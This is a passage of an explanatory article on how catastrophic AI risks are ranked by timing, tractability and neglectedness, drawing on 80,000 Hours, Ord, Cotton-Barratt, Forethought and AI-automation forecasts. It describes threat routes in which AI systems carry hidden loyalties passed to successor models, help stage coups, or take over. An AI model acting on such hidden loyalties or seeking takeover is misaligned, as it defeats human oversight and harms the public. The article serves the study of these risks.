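# Timing and tractability of catastrophic AI risks, and how the risks are ranked against one another

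## What is being compared when AI risks are ranked?

Catastrophic AI risks are ways artificial intelligence could contribute to harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or to lasting damage to civilisation. Definitions differ slightly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and counts existential risk (a threat to humanity's whole long-term potential) as a subset. Governments, AI companies and charitable funders cannot work on every risk at once, so they rank them, either openly or through what they fund. Much of the argument is about timing (how soon a risk could do harm) and tractability (how much a given increase in effort would reduce it).

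The risks being ranked for attention come from four sources. The first is capability concentration, in which a few companies or governments may come to hold AI systems far stronger than anyone else's. The second is great-power competition, in which rivalry between major states, chiefly the United States and China, may reward speed over caution. The third is recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems may take over the research that produces more capable AI systems. The fourth is the security gap, in which AI systems and the software around them may have less protection than they need against likely attackers.

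### How each could end in catastrophe

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, describes a route to disaster for each of the four in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. The longest is a story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex's systems learn to do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power behind US AI. The council's models, which run on Apex technology, forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives of the two firms control nearly every channel through which officials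 and citizens could learn what has happened.

The story is stylised fiction, but it separates a capability lead, which Apex has in 2029, from power concentration, which arrives about six years later. People often confuse the two. Power concentration means a small group's unchecked control over decisions that affect everyone. As 80,000 Hours points out, having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions, because the people who run them now will fight to stay. Whoever holds the lead would still have to seize institutions, amass enough wealth to bypass them, or erode most people's ability to understand events and organise. Even a successful coup would not be enough, since no single government makes all the important decisions today. The lead may also disappear first, if competitors catch up or strong models spread widely. Evidence that one company is ahead is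 therefore only partial evidence that anyone will gain unchecked control.

The route through recursive self-improvement is shorter and more speculative. The first project to automate AI research gets so far ahead that its AI workforce can outthink a whole country, and its owners then persuade others to cede power or quickly build a secret military force. In the route through the security gap, an attacker with a strong lead in offensive cyber operations breaks into many military AI systems at once and uses them to stage a coup. In the route through great-power competition, a government that fears its rival deploys autonomous weapons before testing them properly, and some of those weapons are secretly loyal to one faction. The faction might not need many of them, because a few battalions have taken over countries before by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

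### Four different kinds of thing

These routes constantly cross, and three of them end in a seizure of power. This is partly because they all come from one profile, but also because the four items on the list are of different kinds.

Chin borrows useful terms from engineering standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event is a change in circumstances, and a consequence is the event's outcome. With biological weapons, for example, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other risk sources is somewhat subjective.

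Under this scheme, power concentration is a consequence. A security gap is a weakness, which does no harm until an attacker exploits it. Recursive self-improvement is a process that runs over months or years and enlarges existing hazards. Competition is mainly a risk factor, a condition that does little direct harm but makes catastrophes more likely. *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, restricts the term to anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, and calls anything that lowers it a security factor.

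The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave the standard example in an interview with Andy Fitch about his book *The Precipice*. He said that ruling out war between great powers over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk. The book puts the total risk at about one in six, so a tenth of it is a little over one and a half percentage points. This estimate is a considered guess, and it covers every existential risk, not just those from AI. It also concerns only war, whereas competition can do damage without war by hurrying development.

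What counts as a risk factor depends partly on who is asking. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* gives the example of a specialist in biological threats, who will treat great-power conflict as an external factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will treat bioterrorism as one. The overlap between risks and their factors still matters for ranking. Asking whether competition or power concentration is worse is a bit like asking the same of smoking and lung cancer. Smoking is bad partly because it causes lung cancer, so anyone who scores the two separately and adds the results counts some of the deaths twice.

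### Three dates inside "timing"

People who say that a risk is "near" may mean that the harm could occur soon, that the window of opportunity will close soon, or that work must start soon. Once the window closes, no available action would still reduce the risk. The latest useful start date is the date the window closes minus the lead time, which is how long a remedy takes from its start until it works.

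In the Apex story, the harm is complete in 2035, but the last obvious chance to prevent it comes in 2032, when the president could still stop the merger. If stopping it would take an independent agency able to check the council's economic models, and such an agency needs three years to set up, the work has to begin in 2029. That is six years before the harm is complete, when Apex has only just made its breakthrough and nobody has yet abused anything.

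Hidden loyalties widen the gap between the best time to intervene and the harm itself. 80,000 Hours describes how a secretly loyal AI system could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helps to build, until one of them ends up in the military. Intervening is easiest before the first compromised model starts work on its successors, and a coup might follow years later.

The risk with the earliest harm is not always the one that needs work first. In an invented example, thieves could do serious damage with a stolen AI model at the start of 2028, and the defence takes three months to install. A treaty would avert a danger that is not due until 2036, but states must sign it by 2032, and negotiations take six years. Work on the treaty therefore has to start in 2026, while the defence against theft can wait until the autumn of 2027. How much effort each deserves is a separate question, and there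 are formal models of early versus late work that address it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Dates say nothing about how much good an extra dollar or an extra researcher would do. For that, many funders and career advisers use a formula with three factors. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the approach around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making research project that later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a quantitative form in late 2014:

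- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiply the three and the middle units cancel. What remains is good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value of the money. The reason for splitting it up, as 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* explains, is that nobody can estimate the whole directly, while the pieces are at least open to rough guesses. (80,000 Hours uses the names scale, solvability and neglectedness.)

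Suppose two fields differ only in size. Solving either field's problem would be worth 100 units of good, and doubling either field's resources would solve 10% of its problem.

| | Small field | Large field |
|---|---|---|
| Current spending | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Extra $1 million, as a share of spending | 10% | 0.1% |
| Share of the problem it solves | 1% | 0.01% |
| Good done | 1 unit | 0.01 unit |

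The same million dollars does a hundred times as much in the small field, although the two problems are equally important and tractable. The table assumes that progress rises in a straight line as funding goes from no increase to a doubling. With a logarithmic curve, on which each doubling solves the same share of the problem, the results are about 1.4 units and 0.014, so the comparison hardly changes.

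*Concave and convex altruism* derives the formula from that curve. If total impact equals S × T × ln(inputs), where S is the value of solving the whole problem and T is how easy it is to make progress on it, then the impact of one more unit of input is the derivative, S × T ÷ inputs. This is the three-part product, with 1 ÷ inputs as "neglectedness". The essay warns that the result rests on an assumption about how progress happens, even though it looks like a mathematical truth.

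EA Forum's *Tractability* defines the term more narrowly than ordinary speech does, as the degree to which a given increase in resources would solve a problem, regardless of how hard the problem feels. The formula uses expected values, so a 10% chance of solving the whole problem counts the same as a certain reduction of 10%. A daunting problem can therefore score well if added effort has a fair chance of making progress. Scores can also be low for a problem that looks easy, if the people already working on it have done most of what money can do.

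The size of a doubling also varies enormously between fields. 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people who work on power concentration driven by AI, so a few dozen more would double the field. Doubling all the work on computer security would take a second security industry. 80,000 Hours adds that it is hard to say how tractable power concentration is because so few people have tried anything. Some parts look promising, such as audits that search AI systems for hidden loyalties, but the economic forces that favour whoever owns the machines may be very hard to change. A single tractability score for the whole risk would average over both.

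### Does tractability differ much between problems?

If tractability varies little between problems, rankings could lean on importance and neglectedness, which are easier to estimate. Thomas Kwa argued for roughly this in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022). His baseline is a problem for which doubling the resources solves 10%. One doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable, and such opportunities are rare. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the present resources, to get the same 10%. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are more tractable than that. For example, he thinks a thousand times the resources would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars. He concludes that most problems lie within a factor of ten of the baseline in either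 direction, which is a hundredfold range. The scoring table that 80,000 Hours uses allows for a ten-thousandfold range.

Someone who accepts that one risk is 300 times larger than another cannot easily offset the difference by calling the larger risk intractable. Kwa allows exceptions for problems that are insoluble in principle and for those, such as teleportation, that nobody has a plan to solve.

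The objection most relevant to AI is that work on some problems achieves nothing until effort passes a threshold. A commenter on Kwa's post gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, while raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. *Concave and convex altruism* describes a "valley of zero marginal impact" that projects with start-up costs must cross, and notes that all-or-nothing decisions behave similarly. Very small fields are especially prone to this problem. *A cause can be too neglected* lists the disadvantages of going first, including that there is no earlier knowledge to build on and that everyone in the new organisation is a beginner. *Against neglectedness* observes that the formula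 fails for a field with no resources, because an increase from zero cannot be expressed as a percentage.

Kwa has a fair answer to part of this. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, and it could be almost anywhere across many orders of magnitude, then each doubling has about the same chance of crossing it, so expected returns are logarithmic. The hundredfold range is therefore a reasonable starting point when nothing is known about a problem's structure. It is less useful once people know something about that structure, as they often do with these four risks. For example, each software flaw fixed brings some benefit, whereas a treaty may achieve very little if one of two rivals refuses to sign it.

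In *ITN 201* (2025), a set of notes on errors in such estimates, a writer who goes by Lizka describes a way to misuse the argument without noticing, called the "cause-stuffing pump". Someone starts with a modest problem and widens its definition to include neighbouring problems that are a thousand times more important, almost untouched, and perhaps hopeless. Importance rises a thousandfold, neglectedness barely changes, and tractability, by the hundredfold rule, falls by a factor of a hundred at most. The cause now looks ten times better, though the money still goes to the same work. "Preventing extreme power concentration" is open to this kind of inflation, unlike "auditing AI models for hidden loyalties".

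Lizka trusts the formula for quick comparisons of narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. The four AI risks are broad, speculative and different in structure, so an overall score for each one deserves little weight. The formula is more reliable for narrower comparisons, such as between audits for hidden loyalties and better protection for the computers that store the models.

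## Should risks that may arrive sooner get more effort now?

The three-factor formula doesn't account for timing, so it treats a danger that may be a year away the same as one that may be forty years away, although the distant one could receive decades of further work before anyone has to face it. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre that closed in 2024, tried to add timing to the comparison to help decide when to do a given kind of work and which risks to favour today.

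### Kinds of work that gain from an early start

In 2014 Ord set out how the value of work against existential risk depends on when it is done. One reason he gave for waiting is that people foresee the distant future poorly, so they aim early work badly. Someone who spent a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe might then learn that another risk was worse, that a different part of the AI problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the job anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much if done immediately as if done later.

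Four other considerations favour an early start:

- Course setting, which means working out what to aim at. A change of direction gains more the sooner it comes.
- Self-improvement, such as training people or making an organisation less likely to collapse. There is then longer to use the benefit.
- Growth. Ord guessed that an early hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too quickly may lose its values or fall apart.
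- Serial depth. Some work goes in stages that have to follow one another, as the storeys of a skyscraper do. Ord was least sure of this one, because the business examples he knew of needed a head start of a couple of years at most.

He thought that early work on growth and course setting could plausibly be worth ten times as much as the same labour later. He therefore wanted people to spend more of the following decade on this groundwork and leave more of the direct research on particular risks for later decades. He made exceptions for early research that helps people find out whether a risk is real, or that gives a new subject the academic standing it needs to attract others.

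Ord based his advice on a survey of 174 experts, whose median answer gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The decade he set aside for groundwork ended in 2024, so by his reasoning direct work should now get a larger share of the effort. If human-level AI were expected sooner, that shift should also come sooner.

Nearsightedness is a reason to put off work on distant risks and favour close ones now. In *The Precipice*, Ord turned this into a rule of thumb that, other things equal, favours risks that are soon, sudden and sharp. People can deal with a distant risk later, probably with more resources and a clearer view of what to do. A sudden risk does its damage quickly, leaving the public and governments little time to react. A sharp risk comes without warning shots, the smaller incidents that might alert people.

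The theft of a powerful AI model could be all three. A gradual drift of wealth and influence towards the owners of AI would be neither sudden nor sharp, so the rule would rank it lower. That ranking assumes that people who notice a slow danger can still do something about it. In the Apex story, the officials who might have objected had been getting advice from Apex's own models for years. The rule also holds only "other things equal", so it leaves out how large each risk is and whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

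### Cotton-Barratt's model of early and late work

A year after Ord's essay, Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had given the three-factor formula its quantitative form, tried to answer the question quantitatively in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared safety work for a world where human-level AI arrives within 20 years (the early case) with work for a world where it arrives in 20 to 70 years (the late case). He left out later arrivals because he thought current work would matter less for them.

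The value of a little extra work on either case is the probability that the case happens, multiplied by the chance that the extra work solves its problem. People can at least guess at the probability. For the chance of a solution, Cotton-Barratt used the logarithmic curve from the previous section, in which each doubling of total work on a problem of unknown difficulty adds about the same amount to the chance of success. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* offers some support from mathematics, where people used to prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year.

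The slope of a logarithmic curve is proportional to 1 ÷ r, where r is all the work that the problem will have received by its deadline. Work done today may also be badly aimed compared with work done just before AI arrives, so Cotton-Barratt multiplied by a relevance factor, n. With p for probability, the comparison becomes:

value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p early ÷ p late) × (n early ÷ n late) × (r late ÷ r early)

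The last ratio is inverted because extra work adds less when many people work on a problem. If the risk arrives early, only people working now can help, whereas a late arrival leaves decades for others in a richer world to join them.

For the inputs, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the institute.

| Ratio | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
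| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early case was worth about three times as much, even though the typical colleague thought that case was four or five times less likely.

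This calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe that, so he built a second model with the opposite assumption, in which each field grows exponentially and past attention drives the growth. Someone who makes a field's accumulated work 1% larger today then leaves it 1% larger at every later date. On a logarithmic curve, 1% more work adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the total is small or enormous, so the deadline stops mattering. What still matters is how much effort that 1% takes, which depends on the work done so far, h:

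value of early work ÷ value of late work = (p early ÷ p late) × (h late ÷ h early)

The medians now give 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late case about one and a half times as valuable.

The two results differ because the models treat early contributions differently. In the direct-work model, work done now on the late case becomes a small part of the large effort that case eventually receives. In the growth model, today's contribution brings in more people and keeps its share of the total. Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He also thought the growth assumptions unrealistic, since they require attention to keep growing exponentially until the deadline. Which model fits better probably depends on the project. Recruiting researchers looks more like the growth model, and hardening one company's servers looks more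 like the direct-work model.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Three of the four medians come from five people at one institute, who gave their answers without discussion. Putting the lowest answer to every question into the direct-work model gives 0.12, and the highest answers give 153. The extreme answers may not all have come from the same person, but Cotton-Barratt noted that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion. He was hesitant to take the output at face value, but he did conclude that neither case is several orders of magnitude better than the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical one in the other.

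Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that the model needs the expected value of 1 ÷ r, where r is the ratio of total work in the late case to total work in the early case. This can differ a lot from 1 divided by the expected value of r. If the late case has an even chance of receiving 2 times or 18 times the work of the early case, the average ratio is 10, the same as the colleagues' median. But extra late work is worth 1/2 as much as extra early work in one scenario and 1/18 as much in the other, which averages out at about 0.28, as if the ratio were 3.6. Using 3.6 instead of 10 lowers the result from 3.3 to about 1.2. Uncertainty about how much help the late case will get therefore weakens the argument for favouring the early one, because late work counts most in the scenarios where that help never arrives.

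An appendix extends the direct-work model from AI arrival dates to any two existential risks. If one risk is half as likely as another but will receive a fifth as much work before its deadline, extra work on it is worth two and a half times as much, assuming equal relevance. But Cotton-Barratt meant the logarithmic curve for problems of unknown difficulty, and said that anyone with a better idea of the difficulty should model it directly. This advice applies to much of computer security, where engineers often know what a fix involves.

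In 2015 he also thought that people without a model would probably put too little work into the early case. Near and concrete dangers are attractive to work on, but he thought the fear of looking silly was probably stronger. Someone who prepares for an event with a 1% chance will, 99 times out of 100, seem to have wasted years on something that was never going to happen.

### The same calculation with a 2026 forecast

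More than half of Cotton-Barratt's early window has now passed. Ord published a newer forecast in March 2026 in *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He forecasts when AI will be powerful enough both to take over the world if its goals were wrong and to double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that such AI will arrive within five years. His median date is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

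As an illustration, we can apply the direct-work model to that forecast, counting the next five years as early and everything after that as late, and keeping the relevance ratio at 1.5. The odds of the early case are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and multiplying them by the relevance ratio gives 0.375. Early work is then worth more if the late case will receive more than 1 ÷ 0.375, or about 2.7, times the resources of the early case.

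The direct-work model still favours early work, but by a modest margin and only if the field keeps growing. If the early case comes after exactly five years and the late case in 2038, and we count only work done from now on, the same effort every year gives the late case 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 times as much work as the early case, just short of the threshold. The ratio is about 3.5 if effort grows by 10% a year, and about 6.6 if it grows by 25%. Another research note, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), gives 10% to 25% as the historical range of growth for the effective altruism community.

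The growth model, by contrast, tends to favor work on the late case. At odds of 0.25, it favors work on the early case only if the late case has already received more than four times as much work. That may have been plausible in 2015, but Ord's impression of the specialists in 2026 is nearly the opposite.

### Hedging and betting

Ord argues for a wide spread of dates, starting from the disagreement among well-informed people. Anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many equally informed people are wrong, and most forecasters give ranges that span decades. He thinks the uncertainty is unlikely to clear up before the events arrive, so waiting for better evidence would mean responding in a hurry. He also objects to ministers who pick whichever credible date suits them. Similarly, a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't responsibly plan as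 if it won't.

His remedy is to hedge by giving early scenarios somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. Specialists in AI risk already hedge heavily, and he worries that some may have gone further and be betting on an early date. He isn't certain, since it is hard to see how the field as a whole divides its effort.

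People who bet on the risks arriving soon will neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. Ord gives the example of a book that takes about five years from planning to having influence. On his forecast, it has a 1 in 5 chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stick with it about half the time, even after allowing for AI.

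This calculation is sensitive to the forecast. A person who thinks transformative AI has an even chance of arriving within five years would discount the book's value by half. Ord also concedes in his essay for Forethought that safety and governance work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which raises the value of direct work now and in some cases matters more than the risk of finishing late.

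Late scenarios also change which plans make sense. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different core technology and another US president or two, and export controls on chips may have backfired. A plan built around the people in charge today would then lose much of its value. Advocates who named a year that passed uneventfully would also lose much of their credibility. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that confident talk of early AI could make it harder to get attention for the late case.

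The opposing view is that work aimed at an early date is more likely to remain useful if the date turns out to be wrong. Researchers who prepare for 2028 can still use their experience in 2035 if nothing happens sooner, whereas a field that will mature in 2036 is little use in 2028. Forethought's note on leverage partly agrees, since direct work on short timelines builds a community that can move on to other problems. It adds that some work for long timelines has to start now to be useful at all.

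### Early scenarios are not better for every kind of work

That note is also the most detailed recent attempt to compare dates. It sets aside how likely each date is and asks where a given effort would do most good if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It splits the benefits of such effort in two:

- benefit of preventing an AI takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover
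- benefit of improving the future in other ways = improvement in that value × chance that there is no takeover

Arguments for early work usually cover only how much it reduces takeover risk. That reduction may well be larger on short timelines, when fewer people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. But preventing a takeover achieves less if the world then falls to a dictator or destroys itself in a war.

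Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the value of the future after an avoided takeover by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that the failures in the rows above it have not happened.

| Chance of | Mia: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | Will: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people control nearly everything) | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
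| Avoiding other catastrophes, mainly war and bioweapons | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between value systems | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

(Mia's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order of the dates.) Both contributors rate the 2035 future as the most valuable, 29% better than 2027 on Mia's numbers and 54% better on Will's. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 scenario only if they could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. This comparison doesn't account for how likely each date is.

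Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet that condition. Funders probably don't, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027, so 2035 looks better for them. Forethought tentatively favours scenarios around 2045 for work on everything other than takeover, mainly because society is more likely to survive to benefit from the work in those scenarios.

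The table is too uncertain to rely on heavily. Mia describes several of her numbers as "illegible guesses", and the two contributors differ more than threefold on how likely it is that people with good enough values end up with power. According to the note, the same exercise on another day could easily have put the most valuable future in 2027.

The category "everything other than takeover" includes preventing AI-enabled coups, but the note gives no separate estimate for them. Mia puts the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at about 22% in the 2027 scenario and 7% in the 2045 one. If the risk is three times as high in the early scenario, work against coups might do more good there, even if most other work on the long-run future would do more good in the later one.

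### Which problems can wait for better AI?

More work gets done in Cotton-Barratt's late case because more people join over the decades. AI could add far more work, and sooner. If systems much more capable than any human (superintelligence) can do research, a few months of their labour might exceed everything people do today. A sceptic could then say that only alignment, the task of getting AI systems to have the goals people intend, needs attention now. The sceptic's reasoning is that the other problems no longer matter if alignment fails and AI takes over, and that AI can solve them if alignment succeeds.

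MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, accept that waiting is right for some problems. If AI is about to speed up drug discovery dramatically, a scientist who searches for drug candidates by hand today makes a difference only until that happens. They would also postpone most work on advanced nanotechnology and on technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late, though they want a few people to build expertise. For many other problems, they give reasons not to wait.

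People who want power could use moderately capable AI to take over a country or a company before anyone has superintelligence. They would then control any later, wiser system, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before AI takeover, because a takeover by AI systems will be easier with the help of willing humans who already have some power.

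The case for delaying work on a risk is weak when the harm will arrive before AI that could help prevent it, but stronger when the order is uncertain. AI tools that help officials detect a plot might arrive before AI that makes the plot feasible, and people can influence which comes first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering the data that useful systems will need and removing procurement rules that would keep officials from using them. They also suggest postponing some challenges, for instance through an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now.

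**Early decisions set precedents.** Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how large their drone armies become. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood for nearly sixty years. Nearsightedness counts against acting early here, because the people who write a rule now know less than their successors will, and a bad rule can last as long as a good one. Temporary rules reduce that danger, as do conditional ones, such as a limit on claims to space resources that applies only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

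**Some remedies have long lead times.** Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn a subject well enough to make decisions about it. Superintelligence might draft a treaty quickly without making governments trust each other any sooner. This is a strong reason to start early on remedies that depend on elections, appointments or human learning, but a weak one for work that is mostly analysis, which AI could speed up enormously. However, slow remedies are also the most exposed to nearsightedness, because their designers have to commit long before they can see the problem clearly.

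**Agreement may be easier before anyone knows who will win.** Suppose two countries are racing and neither knows which will win. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has that incentive. Similarly, almost everyone within a country might now support rules against a takeover by a small group, but people will resist those rules once they know they stand to gain from a takeover.

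This last argument holds only if both sides are unsure who will win and can bind themselves to share. A government that is confident of winning has less to gain from sharing, and each side has to believe that the other would keep its promise after winning. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect advanced AI to make treaties easier to verify and enforce. If so, governments may become less willing to agree as they become more able to enforce an agreement, and the best time to agree could be some way into the race. Starting negotiations early could still help, because governments that have already negotiated the terms could sign quickly once verification works.

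The prospect of AI help later is a reason to do less work on a question now, but still some. If there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on the question as people can do today, and it otherwise contributes nothing, human work now keeps roughly half its value. If the chance is 90%, it keeps about a tenth. With logarithmic returns, a sensible portfolio would therefore give the question half or a tenth as much work, respectively, as an equally important one that can't wait.

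A probability as high as 90% needs a good argument. AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is good at political judgement. The best systems might be available only inside the companies that build them. Officials might get excellent advice and not trust it, or get it a month after the decision. These possibilities matter more for a coup or an arms race, where a late answer may be worthless, than for drug discovery, where it is still useful.

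### How fast should a funder spend?

A funder who has chosen a risk still has to decide how much to spend this year and how much to invest for later. Some people recommended spending little more than 1% of capital a year, based on economic models of patient philanthropy that didn't account for AI timelines in any detail. A 2022 model for funders of AI safety gave a very different result.

In that model, a single funder buys research (the knowledge needed to make advanced AI safe) and influence over those who develop it. Unspent money earns a return. Research goes out of date slowly, while influence loses half its value in under three years. Together they determine how prepared the world is. The chance of success rises with preparation along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder looks for the spending schedule that maximises the total chance of success.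 This total is calculated by multiplying the chance that AI arrives in each future year by the chance of success if it does, discounting by 2% a year for other disasters, and adding up the results.

The best average spending per year up to 2030, as a share of capital, came out roughly as follows.

| Median date for human-level AI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
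| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The modellers estimated that the field was spending at most 3% a year at the time, below every rate in the table. In the model, spending rises as the expected date gets closer. When safety is hard, the funder spends fastest if AI is near, because there is no time to save, and slowest if AI is distant, because a small effort would be stuck on the flat part of the curve and it is better to save enough to get past it. This is the threshold problem from the previous section, except that the funder can save up to cross the threshold.

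Choosing the right spending schedule also matters more when AI is expected soon. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule improved the expected result by 39% when the median arrival date for AI was 2030 and the problem was of medium difficulty, but by less than 2% when the median was 2050 and the problem was hard.

The model has about 40 inputs, most of them guesses, and it accounts poorly for research the funder doesn't control. Its builders thought this was probably its biggest weakness, especially for people who expect late AI. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, it leaves out much of what makes the late case crowded. In the model, influence can become more expensive as competition grows, but returns diminish at the same rate every year. Forethought, by contrast, expects large sums to be harder to spend well on short timelines, because there is little time to find and train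 people.

Saved money can be lost, a risk the model represented mostly through a smooth rate of return. The model based its starting capital on an estimate that the effective altruism community had about $32 billion in October 2022. Of that, $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt the following month.

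## How soon could AI research automate itself, and can the process be slowed?

All the calculations about early and late work require an estimated date for advanced AI, which depends heavily on how soon the self-improvement loop starts. AI companies and outside evaluators have begun to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research. In November 2026, one of these measurements led a well-known group of forecasters to move their predicted dates earlier by a year or more.

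### From automated coding to automated judgement

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, divides the loop into stages. In the first stage, AI takes over programming. The group calls this milestone Automated Coder and defines it as the point when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. People at that stage still choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, a skill AI researchers call research taste.

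The next milestone is Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human team and no AI. The speed of human researchers then no longer limits progress. Good judgement also gets more out of each experiment, so it could speed up research even when chips are scarce. A later milestone is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

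Several things could slow the loop. Testing ideas takes computing power, so a company with ten times as much research labour but no more chips can't run ten times as many experiments. Some experiments take weeks, no matter how many researchers a company has. A new idea also doesn't improve the AI doing the research until someone trains a model that uses it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its forecasting model in August 2026, which lowered the model's estimate of the chance of a very fast jump to superintelligence. Finally, ideas get harder to find because researchers use up the easy ones first.

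### When the loop speeds up

METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that build them, published a model in February 2026 that has only eight parameters and shows how these forces combine. Its builder was Thomas Kwa, who also argued for the hundredfold range of tractability. Slightly rearranged, the central equation in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* is:

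growth rate of S = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, the amount of capability developers get from each unit of computing power. L is human research labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does its share so quickly that people can spend all their time on the rest. Their labour therefore counts double when f is 50% and twenty times when f is 95%. The exponents α and ζ set how much research gains from labour and from computing power, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

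The loop accelerates if the growth rate itself rises as software improves. Suppose that staff and chips stay constant and S goes up by 1%. Ideas are now harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by about β%. But better software also automates more tasks, which raises effective labour by v × f percent, where v measures how readily better AI turns into automation. The growth rate rises by α times that amount. So the loop speeds up under its own power only if:

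α × v × f > β

With the ranges Kwa uses, the left side is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so automation in his model speeds up research enormously without causing runaway growth. More staff and chips can still raise the growth rate for a while. Kwa deliberately made his assumptions conservative and left out any separate improvement in research taste. If better AI also picks better experiments, that gain adds to the left side and could raise it above β. The AI Futures Project includes this gain, which accounts for much of the speed in its fastest scenarios.

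### An extrapolation to May 2028

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dated the Automated Coder milestone with a calculation short enough to do by hand. It starts from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. A speed-up of 1x means no help at all, so the forecasters track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2x, an excess that doubles every five months, and a speed-up of 20x when coding is fully automated. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19:

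log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

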